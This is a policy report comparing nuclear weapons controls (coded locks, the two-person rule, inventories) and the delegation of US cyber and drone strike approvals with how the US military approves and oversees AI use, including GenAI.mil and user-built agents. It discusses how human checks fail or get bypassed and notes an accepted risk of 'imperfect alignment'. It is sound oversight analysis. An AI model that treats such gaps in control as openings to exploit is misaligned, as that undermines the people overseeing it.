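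Coded locks conflict with predelegation. As Feaver and Geers explain, a commander who is to act after losing contact with the president must already have everything needed to issue a valid order. That commander could also issue an unauthorized order that looks genuine to everyone below.

According to *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025), coded switches on missiles in the United States restrained launch crews but not their superiors, because senior officers had access to the codes. Such a lock moves the ability to use a weapon up the military hierarchy. It gives civilians that ability only if they also control the people who keep the codes.

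### Forces that went without

The locks took much longer to install than Wiesner's schedule had allowed. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, the US secretary of defense learned that many American battlefield weapons in Europe still had no locks. Installation took about two more years.

Missiles based in the United States did not get locks right away either. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the main land-based missile until a feasibility study was ready. The Air Force later installed a coded switch, but accounts differ on whether it restrained anyone. According to Blair (2015), a former launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, before 1977 crews had to set the unlocking panel to eight zeroes, and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable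 or launch a Minuteman.

Bellovin accepts Blair's account and finds it unsurprising, because the Pentagon was very worried that a lock might prevent a launch in wartime. He adds that some senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took the order for locks as an insult. If Blair is right, a civilian who asked whether the missiles had coded locks would have been told, truthfully, that they did. The civilian would also have had to ask who knew the code to learn whether the locks could prevent an unauthorized launch.

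Missile submarines had no such control until 1997. A commission had recommended locking an essential launch component in a safe aboard each vessel and sending the combination from outside when the president authorized a launch. The Naval Submarine League classes this as use control rather than a permissive action link, because it locks a component of the launch system, not the individual warheads. It therefore would not protect a warhead that someone stole and removed from the launch system.

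Britain has never put permissive action links on its nuclear weapons. Until 1998, according to the UK Defence Journal, the Royal Air Force armed its bombs with a key and a simple lock like those on bicycles. British submarines also need no code from ashore to launch their missiles. In AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, the defence ministry says a launch takes so many people that permissive action links are "not relevant".

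Thieves could hardly board a submarine at sea, and that answer is reasonable for a lone officer, but it is weaker for a crew that follows its captain. Still, Britain could not easily adopt the American system, because the prime minister's sealed letters are for a commander who finds that the government no longer exists, and by then a code held only in London might be impossible to send.

### The two-person rule

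Britain's defence rests on the idea that several people are harder to corrupt or mislead than one. So does the two-person rule, which takes different forms in different countries. Lewis and Tertrais write that some states divide a code between two people, some station a second official beside the first to verify each step, and some send separate orders down separate chains of command for missiles and warheads.

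In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn two keys within a few seconds of each other. The keys are several metres apart so that one person cannot reach both. This guards against one officer launching without an order. A second crew must also turn its keys, in case both officers in the first crew agree to launch without one.

A submarine launch involves more people. Several hold keys or combinations, and much of the crew helps prepare the vessel and its missiles. In a drill that PBS NewsHour watched on the USS Pennsylvania, the weapons officer held the firing trigger, but the trigger could not launch a missile without the others' work. Since 1997, the crew has also needed a combination from outside the submarine.

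In storage, the two-person rule applies whenever anyone has access to a weapon. At least two people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A guard who cannot tell maintenance from sabotage does not count as the second person. At the allied bases in 1962, foreign personnel helped enforce the rule on the Americans, so the people watching each other answered to different governments.

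### What a second person adds

Suppose each of two officers has a 0.01 probability of wrongly joining in a launch. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If their decisions are independent, the probability that both would do so is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times lower than the probability for one officer alone.

Now suppose that the two decisions are correlated, so that one officer's error makes the other's more likely. Let *r* be the correlation, which is 0 for independent decisions and 1 for decisions that always match. Then

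P(both) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *r* = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00109. The probability is about eleven times as high as before, although the correlation is small and neither officer has become less reliable. If the first officer goes wrong, the chance that the second does too rises from 1% to almost 11%. At a correlation of 1 it would be 100%, and the second officer would add no protection.

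A second person therefore helps only to the extent that their judgement is independent. Two officers who trained together, read the same faulty screen and receive the same forged order are likely to make the same mistake. A junior officer who turns a key because the senior one has done so is barely a check. The two-person rule also does not protect against a genuine order that is a terrible idea, because it is meant to ensure that both officers reliably carry out genuine orders.

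The rule also fails if one person can turn both keys, and from what Bellovin has read, missile officers commonly worked out a way to do so. In the example, that would raise the probability from 0.0001 back to 0.01. This weakness was one reason to add a code from outside the launch centre, which neither officer could supply.

Energy Department rules apply the same logic to work on the weapons themselves. For every credible way the work could cause an unintended detonation, they require one effective safeguard and a second, independent one in case the first fails. Safeguards that work only in combination count as one.

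### Screening people and counting warheads

The armed forces also try to reduce *p* itself. Before someone may work with nuclear weapons, officials investigate their background, review their medical and personnel records, check their qualifications and interview them. A certifying official then decides whether they are reliable enough. Checks continue afterwards, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses the job.

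In the example with correlated decisions, halving each officer's chance of error to 0.005 would reduce the joint probability from 0.00109 to about 0.00052. Halving the correlation instead would reduce it to about 0.0006. With these figures, choosing more reliable people and keeping their judgement separate reduce the joint probability by similar amounts. Screening does more to improve reliability than to keep judgement separate, and selecting people of similar temperament might even make their errors more alike.

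Another rule keeps people who know how to bypass a weapon's controls away from the weapons. The Department of Defense bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers secrets about how someone might defeat those controls, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

Keeping count of warheads helps detect loss and theft. Each American warhead has a serial number, and the unit that holds it must account for it when it moves and at regular inventories. These records can show that a weapon is missing and who last had it, but they cannot stop a theft. They work only if people check them against the actual weapons, which airmen at Minot in North Dakota failed to do in 2007 before a bomber left with six nuclear warheads. Accurate records also do not ensure control. In 1962 the American custodians at allied airfields could account for every bomb but could not have stopped the host country from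 taking one.

### The conditions behind these controls

All of these methods depend on unusual facts about nuclear weapons. The weapons are few compared with almost any other military equipment, each is numbered and has a known custodian, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. A weapon with a modern lock is also of little immediate use to anyone without the code. AI meets some of these conditions when a supplier runs the model on its own computers, and almost none when users can download it.

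| Condition | Model on a supplier's computers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Few objects | Few copies, but possibly millions of users | No limit on copies |
| Each one numbered | Supplier can number accounts and record requests | Nobody can number every copy |
| Known custodians | Supplier is known, users may not be | Anyone may hold a copy |
| Almost never used | No | No |
| Useless without a code | Yes, if the supplier requires a login | No |

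The login seems to be the closest match to a nuclear code, but it shows only that a user may enter the system, not that anyone has approved the task. A launch crew receives a code with an order for a particular strike, whereas an AI user receives a password once and can then use the system for whatever they want.

Because AI is used constantly, reviewers would also let through more harmful requests in total. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly passed 1% of harmful requests would together let through one in 10,000. A missile crew may go a career without receiving a real launch order, but an AI service that received a million harmful requests would let through about 100. If the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.1, it would let through about 1,090. Both figures depend on people reviewing every request, which few organizations could afford.

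Even nuclear controls are weaker once use begins. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the American system concentrates on preventing use before the president authorizes it, and argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike, when commanders need to adapt quickly. An AI system in daily use has no comparable long quiet period in which refusing every request would be the safe choice.

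Theft of an AI model is also harder to detect and reverse than theft of a warhead. An inventory would reveal a missing warhead, and recovering it would end the threat. A thief can copy a model without removing the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and recovering one copy would not remove the others. Proposals for coded locks on AI have to account for copies that lack the lock.

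A defence ministry could still recreate, for a narrow purpose, several of the conditions that prevent nuclear use without an order. It could keep a model that proposes targets on an isolated network, give access to a few screened officers, and require a new code from outside before anyone acted on a proposal. If it applied the same restrictions to every clerk who wants help with a memo, it would lose most of the benefit of supplying the tool.

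## Delegating cyber operations and drone strikes

Governments control weapons in regular use mainly by deciding who may approve each use, whereas locks and two-person rules suit a weapon that nobody expects to use. The United States has several times changed who may approve cyber operations outside its own networks and drone strikes away from recognized battlefields. In both cases, the first detailed rules kept many decisions at or near the White House, and a later president delegated many of them to lower-level officials.

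### What the 2012 cyber directive required

President Barack Obama's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20*, a secret 2012 document that leaked a year later, set out the earliest rules for cyber operations that the public has seen. It mainly covered operations meant to disrupt, manipulate or destroy computers and data outside government networks. Cyber espionage mostly stayed under older procedures.

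The president had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which meant loss of life, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, or serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. He also had to approve operations likely to have effects inside the United States. For other operations, agencies needed the consent of the country where the effects would occur, unless the president had approved the military action or made an exception, or the United States was defending itself. Hostile governments do not consent to attacks on their own computers, so the president probably had to decide on many more operations because of this rule.

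The directive also contained a narrow predelegation. The secretary of defense could act alone if an attack was imminent or under way and there was no time to reach the president. The action had to be defensive, nonlethal and no larger than necessary, and the secretary had to report it as soon as feasible. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions also delegated authority in advance for cases when there was no time to reach the president.

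C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019) says the old process required presidential approval for all operations outside American networks, a broader requirement than the one in the text. The committees below the president may have been the greater obstacle. A proposal went up through three levels of the National Security Council, and "anyone could stop the process at any point", Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff said in Breaking Defense's *Trump Eases Cyber Ops, But Safeguards Remain* (2018).

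### Moving approval to the Pentagon

Donald Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Its text is classified, so outsiders depend on officials' descriptions. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, explains in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* that the memorandum lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for urgent military operations. According to Grynkewich, the president delegates authority for a particular mission and keeps some decisions, and the secretary can pass authority on to senior commanders. When a reporter asked whether sergeants would soon be hacking people 100 yards away, Grynkewich said it would be a while before authority went that far down.

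The Pentagon still had to consult other departments, but it now ran the consultation itself. *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon could override the State Department's objections without explaining why and without the White House knowing. The secretary of defense, a civilian, still held the authority, but the other civilians in the process had lost their veto.

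Legal review continued, according to two accounts from insiders. Ney's lawyers asked what a target system was for, which civilians depended on it, and whether the operation stayed within the president's authorization. A defence official told C4ISRNET that before acting, operators check who authorized the operation and what its limits are.

### What Congress could see

In the same month, August 2018, Congress made delegation easier with a law establishing that secret military hacking generally does not count as covert action. Officials had argued over that question for years. A president who orders a covert action must sign a written finding and share it with the intelligence committees. Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (2020), points out that a signed finding stops a president from denying knowledge of an operation, which gives the administration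 a reason to reject bad ideas. The new law accepted approval by either the president or the secretary of defense, so the White House has less reason to do so.

Other reporting rules partly made up for the loss. The secretary already had to brief Congress every quarter. Since 2017, the secretary had also had to notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of a cyber operation intended to have effects abroad in places where US forces were not already fighting.

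The White House nevertheless refused for more than 17 months to show Congress NSPM-13 itself. Senior members of both parties asked for it in February 2019. One of them, Jim Langevin, agreed with the more aggressive policy but called the stonewalling "unacceptable", according to C4ISRNET's *Are Congress and the White House on a collision course in cyber* (2019). Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* (2019) reported that congressional aides wanted to know how agencies would consult one another before an attack. Without the directive, the committees were entitled to hear about individual operations but could not compare them with the rules for approving them.

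Members had read the memorandum by March 2020, after Congress demanded it in the annual defence bill. Langevin said he was now more confident that the necessary checks existed, but he wanted measures of success beyond the number of operations, MeriTalk reported. The same bill created a lasting reporting duty, set out in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (2019). Within 15 days of receiving a new delegation from the president, the secretary must describe it to the armed services committees. When approving a plan under that delegation, the secretary must also tell the committees its objectives and the countries it covers.

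### Revisions in 2022 and 2026

The Biden administration considered taking back some of the Pentagon's authority but settled on a smaller change. The revision that reached Biden in 2022 kept the broad delegation but let other agencies raise concerns through a "documented dispute resolution process", according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. The Pentagon would also have to tell the State Department and the White House why it was going ahead over an objection, but civilians outside the Pentagon would not regain their old veto.

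Lin would require the president's approval for cyber operations that could affect an adversary's nuclear command and control, and leave most others to the Pentagon. Lin would also have the government publish more about which operations need the president's approval. An attacker can make the effects of a cyber operation so small that the victim barely notices, and Lin thinks the argument over whether the White House or the Pentagon should approve cyber operations misses the point.

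In an August 2026 memorandum, Trump extended offensive cyber operations beyond the armed forces. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) announces a programme against foreign criminal groups, led by one director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, in which private companies help conduct operations. According to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a law firm's analysis, the companies first need the government's express written approval, and the process resembles NSPM-13's. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether the effort works.

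### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In 2017, a year before NSPM-13, Feaver and Geers considered advance permission for cyberattacks. They found three similarities between cyber and nuclear war: attacks are fast, they come as a surprise, and few political leaders understand the technology. Speed is an even greater problem in cyberspace, where an attack may do its damage before a commander has gathered any evidence. Some defences will therefore have to respond automatically. Surprise strengthens the case for letting operators act, but makes it harder to specify in advance when they may. Feaver and Geers concluded that cyber permissions might have to be looser than nuclear ones.

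Ballistic missiles "have a return address", but a hacker can work through computers in several countries. The difficulty of identifying attackers mainly hinders retaliation, since a defender can block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it. Cyberattacks also happen constantly, and victims can often reverse the damage, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of predelegation than they did with nuclear weapons.

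Feaver and Geers favoured limiting advance permission mostly to defence, but they expected it to spread, as it had with nuclear weapons, because cyber weapons are less destructive. NSPM-13 bore out that expectation, though it is not predelegation in the strict sense. The president is usually available, but officials consider it too slow to ask him about every operation. The permission is for everyday use, which makes it a closer parallel to AI.

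### Whether delegation increased cyber operations

In April 2019, a senior defence official told reporters that he could count the operations conducted in eight to ten years under the old process on "less than two fingers". He said there had been "many more" since August 2018 but would not say how many. Chesney (2019), in *CYBERCOM's Out-of-Network Operations*, found the first figure implausible at first sight because Cyber Command had been attacking the Islamic State's networks for years. He suggested that the official might have counted that whole campaign as one operation or left out operations that supported a war.

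Later totals are far higher. Cyber Command carried out over 6,000 successful operations in 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* (2025). Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports a 25% rise over the year before. The command did not explain what counts as a mission, so these totals are not comparable with the "less than two fingers" of the earlier period. Officials say approval is faster, but they have not published approval times from before or after 2018.

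The number of operations very probably rose, but delegation was only one possible cause. Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of constant engagement with adversaries in 2018, and Congress removed legal obstacles that August. More recently, the command has supported operations in Venezuela and Iran. Teams that help allies find intruders in their own networks, which need the host country's consent, also deployed more often, from about five times in 2018 to about 25 times in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CYBERCOM Working 25 Hunt Forward Missions This Year* (2024). Obama's directive did not cover network defence carried out with the owner's consent, so a change to its approval rules cannot easily explain that increase. Commanders do, however, credit the new authorities with giving these teams more freedom too.

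### Four sets of rules for drone strikes

Presidents have both tightened and loosened the rules for drone strikes. The table shows who could approve a planned strike outside "areas of active hostilities", the government's term for places where it considered itself at war on the ground.

| Year | President | Who approved a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Obama | The head of the agency proposing it, if other top officials agreed; otherwise the president |
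| 2017 | Trump | Commanders and agency officials, within rules the president approved for each country |
| 2022 | Biden | The president approved each person as a target |
| 2025 | Trump | Commanders, according to press reports |

Obama's 2013 guidance on drone strikes left the decision to him when senior officials disagreed or when the target was an American. Like his cyber directive, it reserved less for the president than many accounts suggest. It set strict standards for a strike: the target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and there had to be "near certainty" that the strike would not harm civilians.

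Trump's 2017 rules dropped the requirement that a target pose an imminent threat, which allowed strikes on ordinary fighters. They kept near certainty that civilians would not be harmed as the normal standard but allowed exceptions. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the rules for some countries applied a lower standard, "reasonable certainty", to adult men.

From his first day in office, Biden required White House approval for strikes, and he issued permanent rules in October 2022. Commanders did not need approval for strikes to defend American or partner forces, an exception that covered many strikes in Somalia. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had relaxed the limits again and widened the range of people whom commanders could target.

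### What the strike figures show

In the government's most complete count, the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside active war zones killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians from January 2009 to the end of 2015. Outside groups' estimates of civilian deaths ranged from about 200 to 900. The Director did not break the figures down by country or year, so outsiders could not check them strike by strike or see what changed after 2013.

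The best figures for later years come from the regional military commands and exclude CIA strikes. In Somalia, the US military reported 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. In Yemen, it reported 131 in 2017 but only 36 in 2018. The same presidential rules applied throughout 2018, yet strikes rose in Somalia and fell by almost three-quarters in Yemen. The timing also makes it harder to attribute changes in strike numbers to the rules. Trump exempted parts of both countries from Obama's guidance early in 2017, months before he replaced it. Strikes in Pakistan had roughly halved between 2010 and 2012, before Obama's guidance existed.

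Strikes in Somalia rose again in 2025. New America, a think tank that tracks them, counted 51 during Biden's four years and more than 100 in 2025. The increase is consistent with the looser rules, but local forces had also begun an offensive against the Islamic State in the north, and Trump announced the first strike there weeks before CBS News reported the rule change. Delegation makes a large increase possible, but these figures don't show how much of the increase came from delegation and how much from having a president who wants more strikes.

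### Which controls survived

Written limits on both cyber operations and drone strikes remained after delegation, although Trump loosened those on drone strikes. The Pentagon says legal review of cyber operations also continued. The clearest loss was other departments' power to stop an operation. Those departments often have to deal with the consequences, as the State Department does when an operation passes through a friendly country's networks.

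New laws strengthened reporting to Congress on cyber operations on paper, but public reporting on drone strikes became weaker. In 2019 Trump cancelled an annual count of strikes and deaths that Obama had required by executive order, which a later president can revoke. A separate Pentagon report on civilian casualties continued because Congress had required it by law, but it does not cover the CIA.

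Outside scrutiny also corrected the official record. The military had maintained that its strikes in Somalia killed no civilians. In March 2019, Amnesty International published evidence that five strikes had killed 14 civilians, and the next month the military acknowledged two civilian deaths from a strike a year earlier. Nobody outside government can easily investigate a secret cyber operation in this way, since it may leave no visible damage.

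Civilians kept the power to take authority back, as Biden showed with drone strikes. But they cannot personally approve every use when a capability is used this often. If the secretary of defense spent ten minutes on each of the 8,000 cyber missions of 2025, the reviews would take about 33 forty-hour weeks. Officials further down must approve most missions, either individually or in groups. The public descriptions of NSPM-13 do not show how far down that authority now goes.

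## Approving AI for use across the armed forces

Somebody approves each American cyber mission, or at least each group of missions, before it begins, but most military uses of AI don't require case-by-case approval. Officials make a series of general decisions, from the president's policy down to a commander's rules, and the user makes the final decision in each case. The table lists the steps in order.

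| Step | Who decides | Main test | Room for waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential policy | President | Four broad aims | President can change it at will |
| Department strategy | Secretary of defense | Speed of fielding, within the law | A board can waive rules that are not law |
| Review of autonomous weapons | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Human judgment, reliability, legality | Deputy secretary can waive it for urgent need |
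| Security clearance of a network | An authorizing official | Acceptable security risk | The board can waive the department's own procedures |
| Commander's permission | Commander | Law of war, rules of engagement, approved design | None for the law of war |
| Use decision | Operator | Training, local rules, own judgment | Commander can change local rules |

An office chatbot does not go through the weapons review, so an official examines the specific product mainly during the network clearance.

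### The president's memorandum

The policy at the top of the chain is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It has four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
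- **Adaptation.** They should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customize it or build their own where security or the mission requires.
- **Assurance.** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and lawful, and agencies must test it. They must also make sure that no supplier can switch it off.
- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and their leaders answer for this.

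The accountability pillar is narrower than its name suggests. Under it, commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations", which concern speech, bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The clause plainly covers a commander whose staff use AI to spy on Americans, but does not obviously cover one whose staff bomb the wrong building on an AI system's advice. Military law and the law of war would still apply in that case. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum describes accountability more broadly, as a chain of command running from the American people through their elected president to the warfighter.

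NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. The word "individuals" seems to exclude AI agents. An agent may carry out an order, but on this reading it cannot be a link between the person who gives the order and the person who is accountable for it. The definition does not require anyone in the chain to approve each use of AI.

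In the memorandum, controllability means the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to "take corrective action as needed". A nuclear lock meets a stricter requirement because it prevents unauthorized acts, while a controllable AI system may act first and have its mistake corrected later. Later correction is good enough for a supply report, but in an air strike it helps only if the person watching has time to intervene. Other rules must therefore provide most of the protection where a mistake would be irreversible.

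### The secretary's strategy

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that aims for an "AI-first" force. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the chief digital and AI officer to arrange deliveries from suppliers so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of public release. The ability to meet that schedule becomes a primary criterion for buying a model.

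Strictly, this requires the department to be able to field a new model in 30 days, not to field every new model. But the same officer ranks AI projects by speed and impact and reports monthly to Hegseth's deputy, so project leaders have good reason to treat the 30 days as a target.

The strategy lists security authorizations, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board under the under secretary for research and engineering, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. That would include test procedures the department wrote for itself. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the department now treated such barriers as operational risks and was "blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

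*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a law article, objects that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. That fairly describes the board's power, but the harm depends on what the board waives. Dropping a safety test could do far more harm than dropping a duplicate form.

In the strategy, Hegseth openly accepted the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning that an AI system does not reliably do what its users intend, because he judged moving too slowly to be a greater danger. Civilian control includes the right to make bad decisions, and Hegseth, a civilian, had the authority to choose faster fielding.

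### Which weapons need senior review

Weapons that select their own targets face a much stricter approval process. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot chose, engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, because under the directive a type of tank is too general to count as an operator's selection.

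Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs the agreement of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research chief. Civilians therefore hold two of the three votes each time, and each reviewer can block the weapon. Among other things, the reviewers must verify that:

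- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force;
- the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area that they intended, or else stops or asks for further instructions;
- testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy interference;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

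Four classes of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from ordinary testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles;
- similarly supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include a jammer.

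The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed drones, mines or anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not apply to someone using a chatbot to plan deliveries. Software that proposes targets, which US forces used heavily in the 2026 campaign against Iran, is harder to classify. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find and rank potential targets, provided that an operator still selects which ones to attack. Such software needs no senior review if it is part of a weapon, and the directive does not cover it otherwise.

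CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The argument is strong because the current exemption assumes that the operator makes a genuine choice, and a review of the missile alone would not test that assumption.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive does not define its best-known phrase, set a minimum level of human involvement, or require a person to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not for manual control of it. A commander might satisfy the directive by studying an area, concluding that only enemy vehicles are there, and releasing a weapon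 that then picks its own targets.

A single standard can thus cover both a ship's defensive gun, which may have seconds to react, and a drone that searches for hours. But "appropriate" then means whatever the three senior reviewers accept. They judge a whole class of future attacks in advance, much as Eisenhower did when he set conditions for his commanders. However, the directive requires a weapon to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets come to differ substantially from those they approved.

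That rule works poorly with monthly model updates, because someone has to decide whether each new model substantially changes a weapon that uses it. If most updates count as substantial changes, reviewers will face a backlog, and if most don't, the weapon in the field may become very different from the one they approved.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reasons for it, the weapon concerned and how long it is expected to last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues would also require a notice when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, because an emergency exception could otherwise run for years.

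The wording of the January strategy appears to let the Barrier Removal Board waive the directive too, because the directive is department policy and not a statute. It would be odd for the board's general waiver power to override a waiver procedure that names the deputy secretary, but the strategy makes no exception for the directive.

### The update due in September 2026

NSPM-11 required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. No update had become public by early December, so as far as the public record shows, the January 2023 text remains in force. Congress might learn of a revision before the public does, because a fiscal 2024 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

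The order alarmed some members of Congress. A week after Trump signed it, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid revision would pose to American and allied troops. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours making the definitions more precise while keeping the existing structure. That would resolve some of the doubt about targeting software without reopening the question of who approves what.

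Congress may write part of the policy itself. The House committee's version of the next defence bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its rules and require procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force involving AI. The Senate committee's version prescribes a far more detailed policy. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Basumallik and colleagues note that it does not directly address the existing waiver, which leaves the waiver's future uncertain.

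### From the network to the user

Before software may run on a military network, an official must accept the security risk and sign an authorization to operate. The official mainly considers whether the software would expose the network or its data, so a chatbot could easily pass and still give bad advice about evacuating casualties. Hegseth's strategy calls for rapid "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts another's authorization instead of repeating the work. This saves time, but more people then depend on one official's judgment.

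The rules now also cover software that staff write with AI's help. The Pentagon's chief information officer approved guidance on it that took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress required a Pentagon team to develop a broader, standard way to assess AI models, covering performance, testing, security and ethics. The team must also devise a process for submitting and approving particular uses. This comes closer than any other step to connecting the approval of systems with decisions to use them. But the framework is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then, a model fielded when Hegseth issued his strategy could have been followed by two dozen newer ones, at a rate of one a month.

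The required assessments cover systems with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users than that. For example, a planning cell of twenty people using an experimental model could do more damage than 20,000 clerks using a chatbot.

Directive 3000.09 requires the leaders of major commands to use autonomous weapons only in ways consistent with their design, testing, training and approval. If a weapon is exempt from senior review because it defends a base, commanders must seek that review before sending it out to hunt for targets. Commanders can set local limits on ordinary AI tools, but the January strategy discourages restraint. Under the strategy, usage and mission impact are to guide future funding, and exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A commander who keeps a tool away from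 a sensitive task may therefore seem to be performing badly.

The operator decides whether to use an AI system. The services must certify that people who operate autonomous weapons are trained to exercise judgment over the use of force, but an analyst needs little more than a login to use a chatbot. NSPM-11 ordered a common AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days. That deadline fell almost ten months after the Pentagon opened its main AI platform to its workforce.

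### GenAI.mil

That platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 to service members, civilian staff and contractors. Its first commercial model was Google's Gemini, and it added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. All the main branches of the armed forces have made it their preferred AI system.

Pentagon official James Mazol says that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump's second term began in January 2025 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). By late September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, more than 20 times as many. Mazol counted about 500,000 of them, or 29%, as "power users" who seemed to use it almost every day.

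*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports more users in that week than Mazol reports for the platform's entire history, although both figures come from the same few days. The figures conflict. One count may include contractors and the other exclude them, or Mazol may have used an older total. Either way, more than half of the workforce has tried the platform.

The platform is mainly for back-office work. Published totals count people, not tasks, so readers cannot tell from them how many requests concern travel claims and how many concern military operations. The mix may change as the models spread. Mazol said the department would extend them from its unclassified network to its secret and top-secret networks, and to programmes with even tighter access. Staff on those networks handle plans and intelligence, so they will be using the same kind of tool closer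 to decisions about force.

Users of GenAI.mil can also build AI agents, and by April 2026 they had created 100,000 to help with their jobs. Whoever sets up an agent decides once what it will do, and it may then repeat the task many times without anyone making a new decision. Building an agent therefore partly means approving its later use, so ordinary staff now make a kind of decision that senior offices used to make. GenAI.mil has far more than the 500 users needed to trigger an assessment, but most of the agents built on it would probably fall below that threshold if assessors treated each one as a separate system.

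The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents. He also said that AI "is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because there was too little computing power. He wants to match the size of the model to the task. The shortage could lead the department to examine individual uses more closely than its safety rules require, though it would be checking their cost.

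### The case for wide delegation

Delegation on this scale seems less unusual when compared with other military work. Commanders train people, set limits and answer for what their units do, but they do not approve each radio call, map or spreadsheet. Hegseth applies the same idea to AI in his strategy, where he favors "small, accountable teams" over process.

Approving each use would also be impractical. Suppose each of the 500,000 heavy users makes ten requests in a working day. If reviewers spent one minute on each of the 5 million requests, the department would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers, and most of the requests they read would be for routine work such as drafting memos.

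An approved platform probably also lets the department see more of its staff's AI use than a ban would, because staff would find ways around a ban. The department can keep records on its own platform, train people to use it and withdraw a faulty model from everyone at once.

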